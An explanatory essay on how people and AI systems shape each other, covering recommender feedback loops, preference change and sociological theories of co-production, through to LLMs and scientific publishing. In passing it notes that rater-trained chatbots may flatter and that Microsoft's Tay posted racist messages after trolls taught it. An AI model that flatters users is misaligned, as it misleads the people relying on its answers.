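# How people and AI systems shape each other's goals and practices

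## What it means for people and AI systems to shape each other

People and AI systems shape each other when each keeps changing in response to the other. A music service trains its software on what listeners play, the software picks much of what they hear next, and what they then play becomes new training data. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) defines coevolution as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". This is a weaker thesis than co-production, the view of some sociologists that technology and social order come into being together and that nobody can explain one without the other. Coevolution requires only that two things affect each other.

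It is less clear what changes in people. *Human-AI coevolution* says in its opening summary that the feedback loop shapes users' later preferences, but its step-by-step description mentions only their later choices. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between preferences and choices.

Ruth, an invented listener, joins a music service in January. At first, one in ten of the tracks she plays is jazz. By April, half are. The service probably had a part in this shift, but it takes some work to say what has changed.

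### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and chooses or ranks what the user sees. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides such a system's operation into collection, learning and serving.

During collection, the service records what people do with its items. A rating is explicit feedback, because the listener means to pass judgement. Plays, clicks and purchases are implicit feedback, which people leave behind without meaning to judge anything. During learning, engineers fit a model $f$ that takes a user $u$ and an item $i$ and returns a predicted response. They adjust it until its average error over the recorded pairs is small:

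$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\delta\big(f(u,i),\, r_{ui}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs, $r_{ui}$ is the recorded response, and $\delta$ measures how far the prediction is from that response. During serving, the model scores the tracks Ruth might hear, and the app shows her the highest-scoring ones.

Ruth's behaviour enters the system during data collection, and the system's output reaches her during serving. Engineers also shape the system, less visibly, when they decide which responses it should predict and how to measure its errors.

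Ideally the average would run over every pairing of user and item, but $D$ contains only the pairings that happened. Ruth can play only what she comes across, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. If she never played a track, she may dislike it or may never have seen it. Ratings are skewed too. In a survey that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had picked for themselves. People tended to pick and rate things they liked, and they were more likely to rate items that were especially good or bad.

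### How a chatbot works

A chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), which is first trained on human writing. Developers gather an enormous body of text and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next in any passage. At this stage the model can continue a text but is not yet much good at answering questions. Developers then train it with human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. Developers usually fit a second model to those judgements, so that it can score answers nobody has rated, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. They also write rules for the chatbot's conduct and train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming.

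People shape an AI system through the writing it is trained on, the ratings they give its answers and the rules they set for it. They also type requests, which a company may keep for later training. The system's output reaches people as replies. If Ruth asks what to play after *Kind of Blue*, the answer draws on what reviewers wrote and on the kind of answer raters tended to like.

The chatbot's output can also become training data for the next model. If Ruth posts a playlist online with a description the chatbot wrote, a developer may later collect that page as training text. Pedreschi and colleagues call this autophagy and cite studies in which LLMs lost linguistic variety after training on text that LLMs had written. They treat training from human feedback as a separate loop, in which people's judgements alter the model and the altered model influences the judgements people give next.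 People take part in every round of that loop, whereas autophagy can continue with hardly anyone involved.

### The claim about speed and scale

People and technologies shaped each other long before AI. Pedreschi and colleagues make this point about the press, radio and television, and add that librarians and friends have always made recommendations. They claim that recommenders magnify pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. This loop differs from the older ones mainly in its speed and scale. A radio station that relied on letters and record sales might take months to adjust, and it played the same programme to everybody. A company can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight. The recommender then influences large parts of a population at the same time, while giving each person different suggestions and recording how they respond.

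The point about scale is easy to accept, but the point about speed is harder to check because, as the same paper acknowledges, outside researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their systems on users' choices. "Faster than ever before" is a fair inference from how the technology works, but nobody outside the companies has measured it. Fast retraining also would not by itself mean that people change quickly. By April, Ruth might be using the ninetieth version of the model while her taste changes at the same pace tastes always have.

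### Goals, preferences and practices

A person's goal is something she is trying to bring about, as when Ruth wants to unwind after work. A practice is a shared, learned way of doing something, such as playing albums from beginning to end or letting an app choose the music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". The three can change separately. Ruth might change her practice by giving up albums for the app's endless mix, but still want to unwind and still rank the same records at the top.

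Preference here means a state of mind, as it must if a person can be steered into playing what she does not much want. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices instead, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Ruth's plays in April simply reveal her preferences in April, and there is no further question of whether the app changed her taste or only her behaviour. The encyclopedia reports the objection that people also have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

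With AI systems, people use "goal" for three things that can come apart:

- The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the error in predicting whether Ruth will finish a track.
- The designer's purpose is what the company wants the system for: subscriptions, perhaps, or contented listeners.
- The behaviour is what the trained model in fact does, which an observer might sum up as "it pushes famous records".

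That last pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Popular items attract more plays, so they weigh more in training, and Chen and colleagues explain that the model then favours them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual measures of engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time) don't count a change in preferences as either good or bad. If a system completely replaced a listener's tastes and she kept listening, it would score well. A company can therefore sincerely want to serve people's tastes and still train on a measure that ignores whether the system changes them. Chatbots have the same three-way split: training may reward answers that raters like, the developer may want true answers, and the finished model may flatter.

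### Five explanations for more jazz

Ruth may have found what she already liked. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, build a model of exactly this. The consumer's tastes, a list of values $\beta$, never change, but she does not know them. Each experience gives her a noisy signal,

$$u_t = \alpha + x_t'\beta + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ describes what she consumed, $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance. She estimates $\beta$ from everything she has tried so far, and her choices follow the estimate. They can swing a long way while $\beta$ stays put. The provider matters because it arranges the experiences. If the app only ever plays jazz in a dinner mix alongside bossa nova, Ruth will struggle to tell which of the two she is enjoying, and a provider can exploit that to slow her learning down. The observation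 that would give discovery away is a difference between enjoyment and expectation: her forecasts of how much she will like jazz climb from January to April, but a given track, once it is playing, pleases her as much in January as it does later. Someone would have had to play it to her in January and ask.

She may instead have learned something about jazz. Perhaps she read that music without words helps people concentrate, and she now plays jazz while she works. Her goal is still to get her work done. We can test this explanation by correcting the belief. If she hears that the claim is false and goes back to her old records, she was listening to jazz because of the belief.

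Her taste may really have changed, so that she ranks jazz below pop in January and above it in April, given the same tracks, occasion and information. The best evidence would be repeated comparisons of unlabelled tracks, including some well after the recommendations stop.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, denied that even this requires a change in taste, using music as their main example. Listening builds skill, a kind of capital, so each further hour yields more "music appreciation". The listener then consumes more appreciation, though her underlying tastes haven't changed. They admit that the thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Their account mostly moves the question from taste to skill. Ruth chooses records, not "appreciation", and her ranking of records has changed, which is what someone worried about the recommender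 wants to know. A test of her ear might show whether her skill had grown too, though skill and liking would probably grow together.

Her options may have changed instead. The app moved jazz to the opening screen, and the folk albums she used to play are no longer in the catalogue. If this is the explanation, her old listening pattern should return almost at once when January's opening screen and catalogue are restored.

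Lastly, Ruth could be listening to jazz out of habit. At seven each evening she presses the same button, and jazz comes out. If asked just before she presses it what she would like to hear, she names something else or has no view. If the button were moved, she would stop listening to jazz, whereas someone who wanted jazz would go looking for it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) also points out that behavioural data cannot reveal what people want to want. The paper makes this point about recommenders in general, but it fits Ruth well enough. She might want jazz every evening and wish she didn't, if listening had replaced her piano practice.

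### What a listening log cannot settle

Several of these explanations may hold at once, and each can produce the same log of plays. Suppose the odds that Ruth plays jazz equal the odds that a track on her screen is jazz, multiplied by a number $k$ that measures how strongly she favours jazz. In January, a tenth of the tracks on her screen are jazz and $k=1$, so a tenth of her plays are jazz. In April, half of her plays are jazz. Perhaps half the tracks on her screen are now jazz and $k$ is still 1, or perhaps the screen is unchanged and $k$ has risen to 9. Or neither may have changed, and she now presses the jazz button without choosing on 44 per cent of occasions.

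A log that also recorded what was on the screen would help show whether the available options explain a user's choices, but Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers typically lack even that data. Inferring preferences from those choices also requires an assumption about how people choose. Because preferences are unobserved, Carroll and colleagues explicitly assume that the rule linking a user's preferences to her choice from a given list is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that there is no simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. Economists do so by assuming that people choose rationally, but the paper argues that someone who fails at something she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

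Work on recommenders often skips this step. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures how far the categories of items in people's Amazon reviews shift over time, how much their average ratings vary and how many of the items are new to them. It concludes that "preference evolution" is a dominant pattern. That label does no harm when the goal is to predict the next purchase. But a parent who reviews a pram one year and a school bag a few years later has an older child and may have the same tastes as before.

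*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles and separates observational studies, which struggle to establish causes, from controlled studies, which compare groups that receive different recommendations. A controlled study could establish that the recommender caused Ruth's extra jazz, but not which of the five explanations was correct, unless it also measured something besides plays. The survey sorts everything the articles measured into nine outcomes, including diversity, concentration and volume. None of them is a change in what people want, though radicalisation, which covers a person's attributes moving towards an extreme, comes closest. This limits much of the evidence on whether AI changes preferences, because most of it concerns behaviour.

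Asking people directly helps, but their answers only partly match their clicks. Among 698 news readers in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the category a reader clicked most appeared among that reader's stated interests 77 per cent of the time. Across all categories the match was moderate, with an average similarity of 0.45 on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. The paper does not conclude that the stated interests were wrong, and it would be equally hasty to conclude that the clicks were.

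*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) is the study closest to Ruth's case, and it measured attitudes and behaviour separately. It recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, they received a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks, then no mixes for four more. One group's mixes ranged widely across electronic styles, while the other group heard only trance. Participants' openness to electronic music had risen slightly by the end of the mixes, but a month later the rise was no longer statistically significant. That looks more like an effect of exposure than a lasting change of taste, but everyone received recommendations, so there is no untreated group for comparison.

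In the same experiment, 15 people in the varied group went on to open the playlist in the median session, compared with 9 in the trance group, yet the varied group seems to have liked the music less (a weaker result, with a p-value of 0.10). A service that counted opened playlists as a sign of liking would have ranked the two sets of music in the wrong order.

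## Co-production and the rival accounts of technology and society

A listening log doesn't show what changed in Ruth or what caused the change. The cause might be the software, the company behind it, other listeners, or some mixture that nobody can separate. Sociologists and philosophers have argued about the question of cause since the 1980s, mostly in studies of bicycles, power lines and laboratories, and researchers will look for quite different causes depending on which account they follow.

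One invented example can illustrate all of these accounts. An app plays short videos one after another, and its software picks each clip by predicting how long the viewer will watch. Advertisers pay for the viewing time, and the company gives a share of that money to the people who post. In the first year, home cooks upload ten-minute lessons. Three years later, the usual cooking clip lasts forty seconds, the cooks call themselves creators, and few viewers will watch a whole lesson.

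### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society then adapts to it. A determinist would say that once phones could stream video and software could predict attention, somebody was bound to build this feed and cooking lessons were bound to shrink.

Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, reject the first claim. They open with an elevated road in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. Its concrete pillars had vertical steel rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried about it, but strengthening the road had been delayed by a lack of money, which resulted from political decisions about taxes and electoral priorities. Bijker and Law conclude that technologies, including those that work, "might have been otherwise". The example shows that politics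 shaped one road, but engineering may still compel some choices, since a weak pillar fails in a strong enough earthquake regardless of politics.

Few scholars now defend determinism, though Jasanoff (2004) notes in *States of Knowledge* that it still dominates popular writing about new technology. Determinism is at least easy to test. Suppose a second company uses the same kind of model on the same phones, but earns its money from subscriptions and trains the model on ratings that viewers give the next day. If its cooking clips stay at ten minutes, the technology alone did not shorten the first company's clips.

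### The social construction of technology

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) applied to technology a rule from the sociology of science, that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, physicists came to accept X-rays and to reject N-rays, a supposed radiation that turned out not to exist. Under this rule, a sociologist may not say that physicists accepted X-rays because they are real but rejected N-rays out of prejudice. Pinch and Bijker wanted to treat machines the same way, so that the fact that a design "works" is something to explain rather than the reason people adopted it.

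*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* sets out their method in three stages. The researcher first shows interpretive flexibility, meaning that people disagree about what the artefact is. The researcher then traces closure, the process by which one version wins and the disagreement stops, and finally links that process to the wider society. The method focuses on relevant social groups. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a group is relevant when its members explicitly give the artefact the same meaning. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, these groups included producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The athletic riders saw the bicycle as a way to show off their nerve, while others saw it as dangerous.

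Closure can happen without anyone solving the original problem. Manufacturers could advertise a bicycle as safe and persuade people that the matter was settled, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. The problem could also change. UMSL's course notes, *The Social Construction*, summarise the case of the air tyre, which Dunlop offered as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists were not bothered by vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. It won them over because it was faster, so it succeeded by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind.

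A researcher using this method on the video feed would begin by identifying what the feed means to each group. Viewers might see it as a way to rest, parents as a distraction from homework, cooks as a place to show their work, and advertisers as a way to get people's attention. The skip gesture could have a history like the air tyre's, with designers adding it so that viewers can escape a dull clip and the company keeping it because every skip is a training signal. If the company then adds a reminder to take a break and announces that it has dealt with overuse, that is rhetorical closure. On this account, clips are short because the groups who wanted short clips prevailed.

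The method is easier to apply to the bicycle than it would be to the feed. Once the diamond frame became standard, the bicycle changed little from year to year. A company can retrain a recommender without telling anyone, so the groups may agree about an app that has already changed.

### Scripts and configured users

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, thought that social constructivists paid too little attention to how much objects resist change. In her chapter of Bijker and Law's book, she argues that designers guess the tastes, skills and motives of a thing's future users and build those guesses into it. She calls the result a script. Like a film script, it sets out roles and a setting, but users may refuse the roles or play them differently.

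Her best case is a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency sent to Africa. The designers wanted it to work under all circumstances. They fixed the length of the wires because longer ones would have reduced its performance. To stop people tampering, they chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries and left out a separate switch. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach, so users often struggled to turn the light on or off. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or batteries. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year instead. Each of these decisions made sense to designers whose clients were a donor agency and a government, but the result was a kit designed as if users would never need to touch it.

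Akrich admits that she noticed none of this in Paris. She understood what the plugs meant only when she saw real users behave differently from the imagined one. Her method is to compare the imagined user with real users.

In the video feed, the first clip starts before the viewer has chosen anything, and the search box is hard to find. The designers wrote the script for someone who is ready to scroll and has nothing particular in mind. Like the African electrician, a viewer who wants to learn to bone a chicken has no place in the design. She may resist by saving clips and assembling her own lesson. Akrich would explain the clip's forty-second length by the role written for the viewer, and would expect to find evidence of that role wherever viewers refuse it.

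The British sociologist Steve Woolgar, who had observed a computer manufacturer testing its machines on the public, described something similar in 1991 as "configuring the user". A company configures its user by defining who that user is and limiting what they are likely to do. Researchers can identify a script by examining the finished object, whereas configuring is an activity that goes on in trials, manuals and helplines as well as in design. At the video company, it would include the meeting where managers decide that a satisfied user is one who watches for longer.

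### Actor-network theory

Pinch and Bijker count only people as actors. In actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour did most to develop and in which Akrich also worked, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what others do, and the researcher describes people and things in the same terms. Latour explains why with the example of a person who wants revenge and has a gun, which the online course provider FutureLearn retells. The person and the gun change each other and together form a new actor with a new course of action, killing. Latour calls this change of course translation. Neither the person's intention nor the gun's mechanism is enough to explain the killing on its own.

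Actor-network theory is a theory only in a loose sense. In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) compares it to "a pencil or a brush" rather than to a shape drawn with one. He argues that researchers have to follow the work and the changes that pass along connections, not just show that the connections exist.

An actor-network study of the feed would follow one cook who sets out to teach people to make a stew. The ranking model ranks clips higher when people keep watching, and she sees on her phone that half her viewers leave while she is peeling onions, so she cuts that part. The advertiser's contract and the phone's upright screen each change her plan a little more, until she is trying to keep people watching past the third second instead of teaching them to make stew. The study would explain the shorter clip as the sum of these changes, which actor-network theory calls translations,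 without citing "technology" or "society" as a cause. It would count the ranking model as an actor just as it counts the cook.

### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a narrower process, which he called a looping effect. People, unlike metals, can respond to being classified. They adopt the label, resist it, or organise around it, until the classification no longer fits them and experts must revise it. In a case that Jasanoff retells, American courts and policy makers of the 1980s turned child abuse and recovered memory into "social kinds", then generated evidence of both on a scale unmatched in other Western countries. Hacking argued that a new category gave people a new way to understand their past and themselves, not that the abuse was imaginary.

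If the video company tells some viewers that they are "serious home cooks", a few will buy better knives and start posting. Others will skip recipes to lose the label. By next year the group will behave differently, and the company will have to redefine it. Hacking's idea would explain why the people who post came to see themselves as creators, which determinism barely addresses. His idea explains less about viewers who never learn how the company has classified them. The label can still change what they see and therefore what they do, which computer scientists model mathematically as performative prediction, but the viewers' own understanding of the label plays no part.

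### Co-production

According to Jasanoff, Latour formally introduced the term co-production in 1993. Her own book gave it the form most scholars now use. She proposes that the ways in which people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge depends on institutions, money and trust, which in turn depend on knowledge. The proposition also covers technology, as knowledge in material form.

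She objects that social construction treats "the social" as coming first. A researcher who explains the bicycle by the interests of athletic young men takes those interests as given, though they too have a history. She wants an account in which neither side comes first, and a dispute in colonial Mauritius, which she takes from the historian William Storey, shows what that might look like. In the 1920s and 1930s, small planters there grew Uba, a heavy sugar cane. Factories paid by weight, so the planters did well, although Uba contained less sugar than the canes on the big estates. In 1937 the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for it. The planters rioted and the economy came to a standstill. The British government settled the dispute partly by handing out new hybrid canes, which yielded so much that the disagreement over price no longer mattered. It solved a political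 problem by replacing a crop that itself embodied an earlier bargain between the same people.

Jasanoff finds that co-production recurs at four sites. The first is *identities*. Patients in a French muscular dystrophy association, for example, took a genetic disease as part of who they were, and on that basis became partners in research. *Institutions* store accepted ways of knowing and apply them to new problems. *Discourses* are the vocabularies people develop to talk about a new thing, often by adapting legal or medical language. *Representations* include models, maps and measurements. When scientists began to represent climate as one global system instead of a collection of local weather patterns, they also gave governments a reason to build global bodies to manage it.

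The literature she gathers has two strands. Scholars in the constitutive strand study how new things, such as a cloned sheep or an ozone hole, come to exist for people as settled parts of the world. Scholars in the interactional strand start from a world already divided into science and politics and study what happens when knowledge claims conflict. Her leading example of the second strand is the quarrel in seventeenth-century England between Robert Boyle, who experimented with an air pump, and Thomas Hobbes, who doubted that such experiments could establish facts. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer argued that the two men were also disputing whose word a society recovering from civil war should trust.

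For the video feed, the constitutive question is how "engagement" came to exist. Before companies recorded seconds watched, nobody could buy them or earn a living by supplying them. The measure (a representation), the paid creator (an identity), the advertising market (an institution) and talk of "content" (a discourse) developed together, and each gave people a reason to keep the others. The interactional question arises when parents call the feed addictive and the company answers with figures on satisfaction. Somebody then has to decide whose measurement counts, and that decision also partly settles who may regulate the company.

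Jasanoff's view goes further than the coevolution that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, in which viewers and the model already exist and then change each other. On her view, the "viewer" the model predicts, a person described by seconds watched, is partly a product of the same arrangement.

She calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complicated events without leaving out half of them. It is not a theory in the usual sense, and she writes that scholars should not present it as having "lawlike consistency and predictive power". For prediction, she claims little more than that it might help people imagine how change could come about.

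"Co-production" has another meaning in public administration, where Elinor Ostrom and others used it from the 1970s for services that citizens help to provide, as when residents watch over a street alongside the police. Research funders use it in a similar way for projects that bring scientists and the public together. In a 2014 Future Earth interview, *To be inclusive, you need more voices*, Jasanoff jokingly calls this "Miramax co-production", after the long list of contributors at the end of a film. People arrange this kind of co-production to get a better result, whereas co-production in her sense is "going on in the world, like it or not". If the video company invited viewers to help write its ranking rules, that would be co-production in Ostrom's sense, but co-production in Jasanoff's sense would already have been under way.

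### Can designers put values into an AI system?

Engineers often speak of building fairness or safety into a system. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, use co-production to argue that this is a mistake. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. A value is something that a person or group regards as important. Social values are abstract, and people reinterpret them. Respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to require doctors to get informed consent from the patients they experimented on.
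2. "AI" can mean a computational artefact, which is to say algorithms, programs and machines. It can also mean a sociotechnical system, which includes the people who design, feed, use and respond to those machines.
3. Code has social meaning only because people agree on one. A programmer may write 0 for male and 1 for female, but nothing in the digits is male or female.
4. Values and computational artefacts are therefore different kinds of thing, and nobody can put the first into the second.
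5. In a sociotechnical system, people and their values are there from the start. They attribute values to the system because of its effects and its dealings with things they care about, and these attributions can change while the code stays the same.
6. So "embedding" is the wrong description in either sense of AI.

Their main example comes from a 2019 study by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an ad for jobs in science and engineering. The ad was deliberately gender-neutral, yet a social network showed it to fewer women than men. When a user opened a page, an algorithm ran an auction among advertisers, based on their bids and a prediction of whether the user would click. Advertisers selling products especially value younger women as an audience, so reaching them cost more.

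Suppose an employer will pay up to 0.60 euros to show a job ad to anybody, while a cosmetics firm bids 0.80 for young women and nothing for men. If the predicted clicks are equal, the highest bid wins, so young women see the cosmetics ad and men see the job ad. The rule treats every bidder alike and does not mention gender. An engineer would not find the bias by reading the rule alone, because the bias comes from the rule and the other firms' bids together.

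That is strong evidence against looking only at code, but it gives less support to step 4, the weak point of the argument. A recipe and a wish to save money are also different kinds of thing, yet a thrifty cook can write a recipe that reliably produces cheap meals in ordinary kitchens. Someone who says thrift is built into the recipe means roughly that it has this effect, and need not think thrift is an ingredient. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves allow that engineers on a team may agree to call a line of code an instance of a value if it helps them work, but they think this misleads everyone else.

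The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose 2020 paper Johnson and Verdicchio criticise, has a similar answer. He distinguishes embedded values, which designers give a system through repeated design and redesign, from realised values, which come about when people use it properly. Johnson and Verdicchio challenge him with the example of Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, which its designers intend to defend Israeli lives. They ask whether that value becomes "disembedded" if Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through while the code stays the same. Van de Poel can reply that the value is still embedded but no longer realised, much as a lock that a burglar has picked is still a device for keeping people out. His distinction survives the example, but he still has to explain which conditions of use count as proper. That is the whole difficulty in the case of the job auction, since the cosmetics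 firm was using the system exactly as intended.

By 2024 the two sides had moved closer together. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether it is fair depends partly on the algorithm itself, but also on whether officials may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal. They add that values both guide what people do with technology and emerge from it. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept nearly all of this, but the two sides still disagree about whether "embedded" is a useful word for the algorithm's contribution.

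*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the best reason for keeping some such word. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued that designing an artefact can be a way of settling a political dispute. His famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's roads, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses and therefore the poor people who rode them. Jasanoff calls the example historically problematic, and the sociologist Bernward Joerges has challenged it in detail. The logic doesn't depend on Moses's motives, however. A low bridge still blocks buses after everyone who wanted them blocked has died, whether or not anyone attributes a value to it. Winner also claimed that adopting some technologies, such as nuclear power, requires certain social arrangements. In a weaker version of this claim, the technologies are only strongly compatible with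 those arrangements.

Akrich answers Winner with the case of electricity in the Ivory Coast. The state wanted power lines on public land, so villages had to divide collectively owned land into public and private plots. Electrification thus helped turn villagers into individual owners and, through the electricity bill, into local taxpayers. The network clearly had politics, but officials still needed the villages' consent, which they won with the prospect of better teachers and health care as well as light. Designers can assign roles to people, but people have to accept them.

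The company running the video feed should therefore examine both the training objective and the arrangements around it. The objective rewards seconds watched, which stand for enjoyment only because the managers have agreed to read them that way. Changing the objective might well help, and so might changing how advertisers pay, an option that inspecting the code would not suggest. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can fix some problems, provided it covers more than the code.

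### Whether co-production can be wrong

Co-production seems open to the charge that it fits every outcome and therefore explains none. If cooking clips had grown longer, a co-productionist could have given an equally good account based on patient viewers, long-form creators and a market for loyalty. Jasanoff recognizes this problem. She asks whether the idea amounts to more than a children's song about everything hanging together, and concedes that it calls for "illustration rather than proof".

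Her reply is that an idiom should be judged by what it lets people notice. Stigler and Becker also asked readers to judge their claim about stable tastes by its usefulness, and in both cases it is fair to ask what the idea is useful for. Co-production is useful for finding things that other accounts take for granted, such as the existence of a number called engagement. Particular histories written in the idiom can also be false. Storey's would be in doubt if the records showed that the Mauritian planters had calmed down before any hybrid canes arrived. For the feed, someone could check whether advertisers were already buying seconds of attention, and cooks already making a living from them, years before the company measured anything. If so, the claim that the measure, the market and the occupation developed together is wrong about this company.

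Such tests cannot confirm or refute the general proposition of co-production. That seems tolerable in a vocabulary but would be a serious fault in a causal theory, so co-production is not evidence that an AI system changed what people want. Finding out whether a feed shortened people's patience, for example, takes a controlled study. Co-production can suggest where to look, including in scientific publishing, where AI may be changing both the papers and the standards for judging them.

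### Whether these accounts overlook power

In 1993 Winner argued that the constructivists study the groups that take part in shaping a technology but neglect those it harms and those who never got a say. He also criticized them for saying little about the consequences of technical choices, or about the deeper economic forces that determine in advance which choices are open. Their method, in his view, gives researchers no basis for calling any outcome bad.

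The complaint about missing groups is hard to answer within the method, because a group becomes relevant only by explicitly giving the artefact a meaning. The women who never saw the job advertisement could not do this because they did not know the artefact existed, though they had the most to lose. Johnson and Verdicchio count them among the people the system affects, but a researcher who starts by listing the people who talk about a technology would miss them.

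Constructivists have replied to Winner's criticisms. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* responds to the charge about judgement by arguing that Winner misunderstands the kind of relativism involved, and that people can judge and act without absolute standards. *The social construction of technology* accepts the criticism and adds ideas from organisational sociology and political economy to explain why some groups have more influence. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, combines close study of particular designs with a political critique that draws on Marxist and Frankfurt School thought. The last two revise constructivism to meet the criticism, which suggests that Winner had found a real gap.

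Jasanoff agrees with part of the complaint and applies it to Latour. She finds little in actor-network theory about who wins and who loses when a network forms. But she thinks Winner treats power as too fixed. If capital or the state simply reproduces itself in every bridge and power station, it is hard to explain why old orders sometimes collapse. Co-production is supposed to be a way to study how power persists in places where political scientists seldom look, such as research methods and climate models.

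The idiom of co-production can describe how people and AI systems shape each other, but it gives no way to compare how much influence each has. At a video company, an engineer can change the ranking for everybody in an afternoon, while a viewer can skip a clip. Saying that "each shapes the other" is true, but it hides this difference. Anyone applying the idiom to AI also has to establish who can change the system, who can see the data, who can leave, and what they would lose by leaving, none of which the idiom itself calls for.

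### Whether treating people and machines alike hides responsibility

If the person and the gun together do the killing, the person may try to escape some of the blame. Companies that blame "the algorithm" raise the same worry. Talk of machines as actors could encourage what Johnson and Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of overlooking the people around a system.

Actor-network theorists can answer that their symmetry is a rule for describing events and does not assign blame. A researcher who traces the video feed's connections will reach the manager who chose to reward seconds watched, whom a vaguer complaint about technology would leave out. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, is a similar case. It began posting racist messages within a day, and Johnson and Verdicchio object to explanations based only on its software, because internet trolls had coordinated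 to teach it. An even-handed description includes the trolls without excusing Microsoft, which had released a program that learned from strangers.

Still, researchers cannot use a description that gives everything the same status to judge who should have known better. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science broadly sympathetic to Latour, insisted that people form intentions and goals and that machines do not yet do so. Kudina and van de Poel likewise hold that people remain the moral agents even though technology shapes their decisions. Treating people and machines symmetrically can help researchers establish what happened, but anyone making an ethical or legal judgement has to restore the distinction between them.

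Akrich had already noticed that designers distribute blame along with tasks. Once the contractor had forbidden local repairs, an owner who called in an electrician would be at fault if the solar panel broke. A "not interested" button on the video feed could work the same way. It gives viewers some control and also lets the company say that anyone who dislikes what she sees should have pressed it.

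## A test case: AI and the practice of research

Scientific research is a good test case for co-production because researchers keep unusually full records of their practice. They date and sign their papers and publish the rules for judging them. A simple rival explanation is that AI made papers easier to produce, so researchers produced more of them, and editors and reviewers are struggling to cope. Jasanoff's four sites (institutions, identities, discourses and representations) are useful here only if they explain something about research in 2026 that the simpler explanation doesn't.

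### How far "more papers" goes

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, then used the differences in wording to flag later abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged paper. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted, adopters posted 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9 per cent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN (social science and law). Scholars with Asian names gained most, as one would expect if the models mainly help people write in English.

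These findings are associations. Because the study dates adoption from a paper, an author starting a busy spell is more likely to be counted as an adopter at that point, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this.

The widest study so far found much less change in the papers themselves. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each yearly measure $y_t$, such as the average number of references, they fitted a line that can bend in 2022:

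$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (t-2015) + \beta_2 \max(0,\ t-2022) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the yearly trend up to 2022, $\beta_2$ is the change in that trend afterwards, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the observed value and the fitted line. If LLMs had transformed a measure, $\beta_2$ should differ clearly from zero.

The use of some individual words did change. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022 (including *underscore* and *establish*), 199 declined (including *good* and *happen*), and another 71 rose and then fell. *Delve* was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models and to people learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI. Writers picked up a habit from a machine and then backed away from it, which is a small example of people and AI shaping each other.

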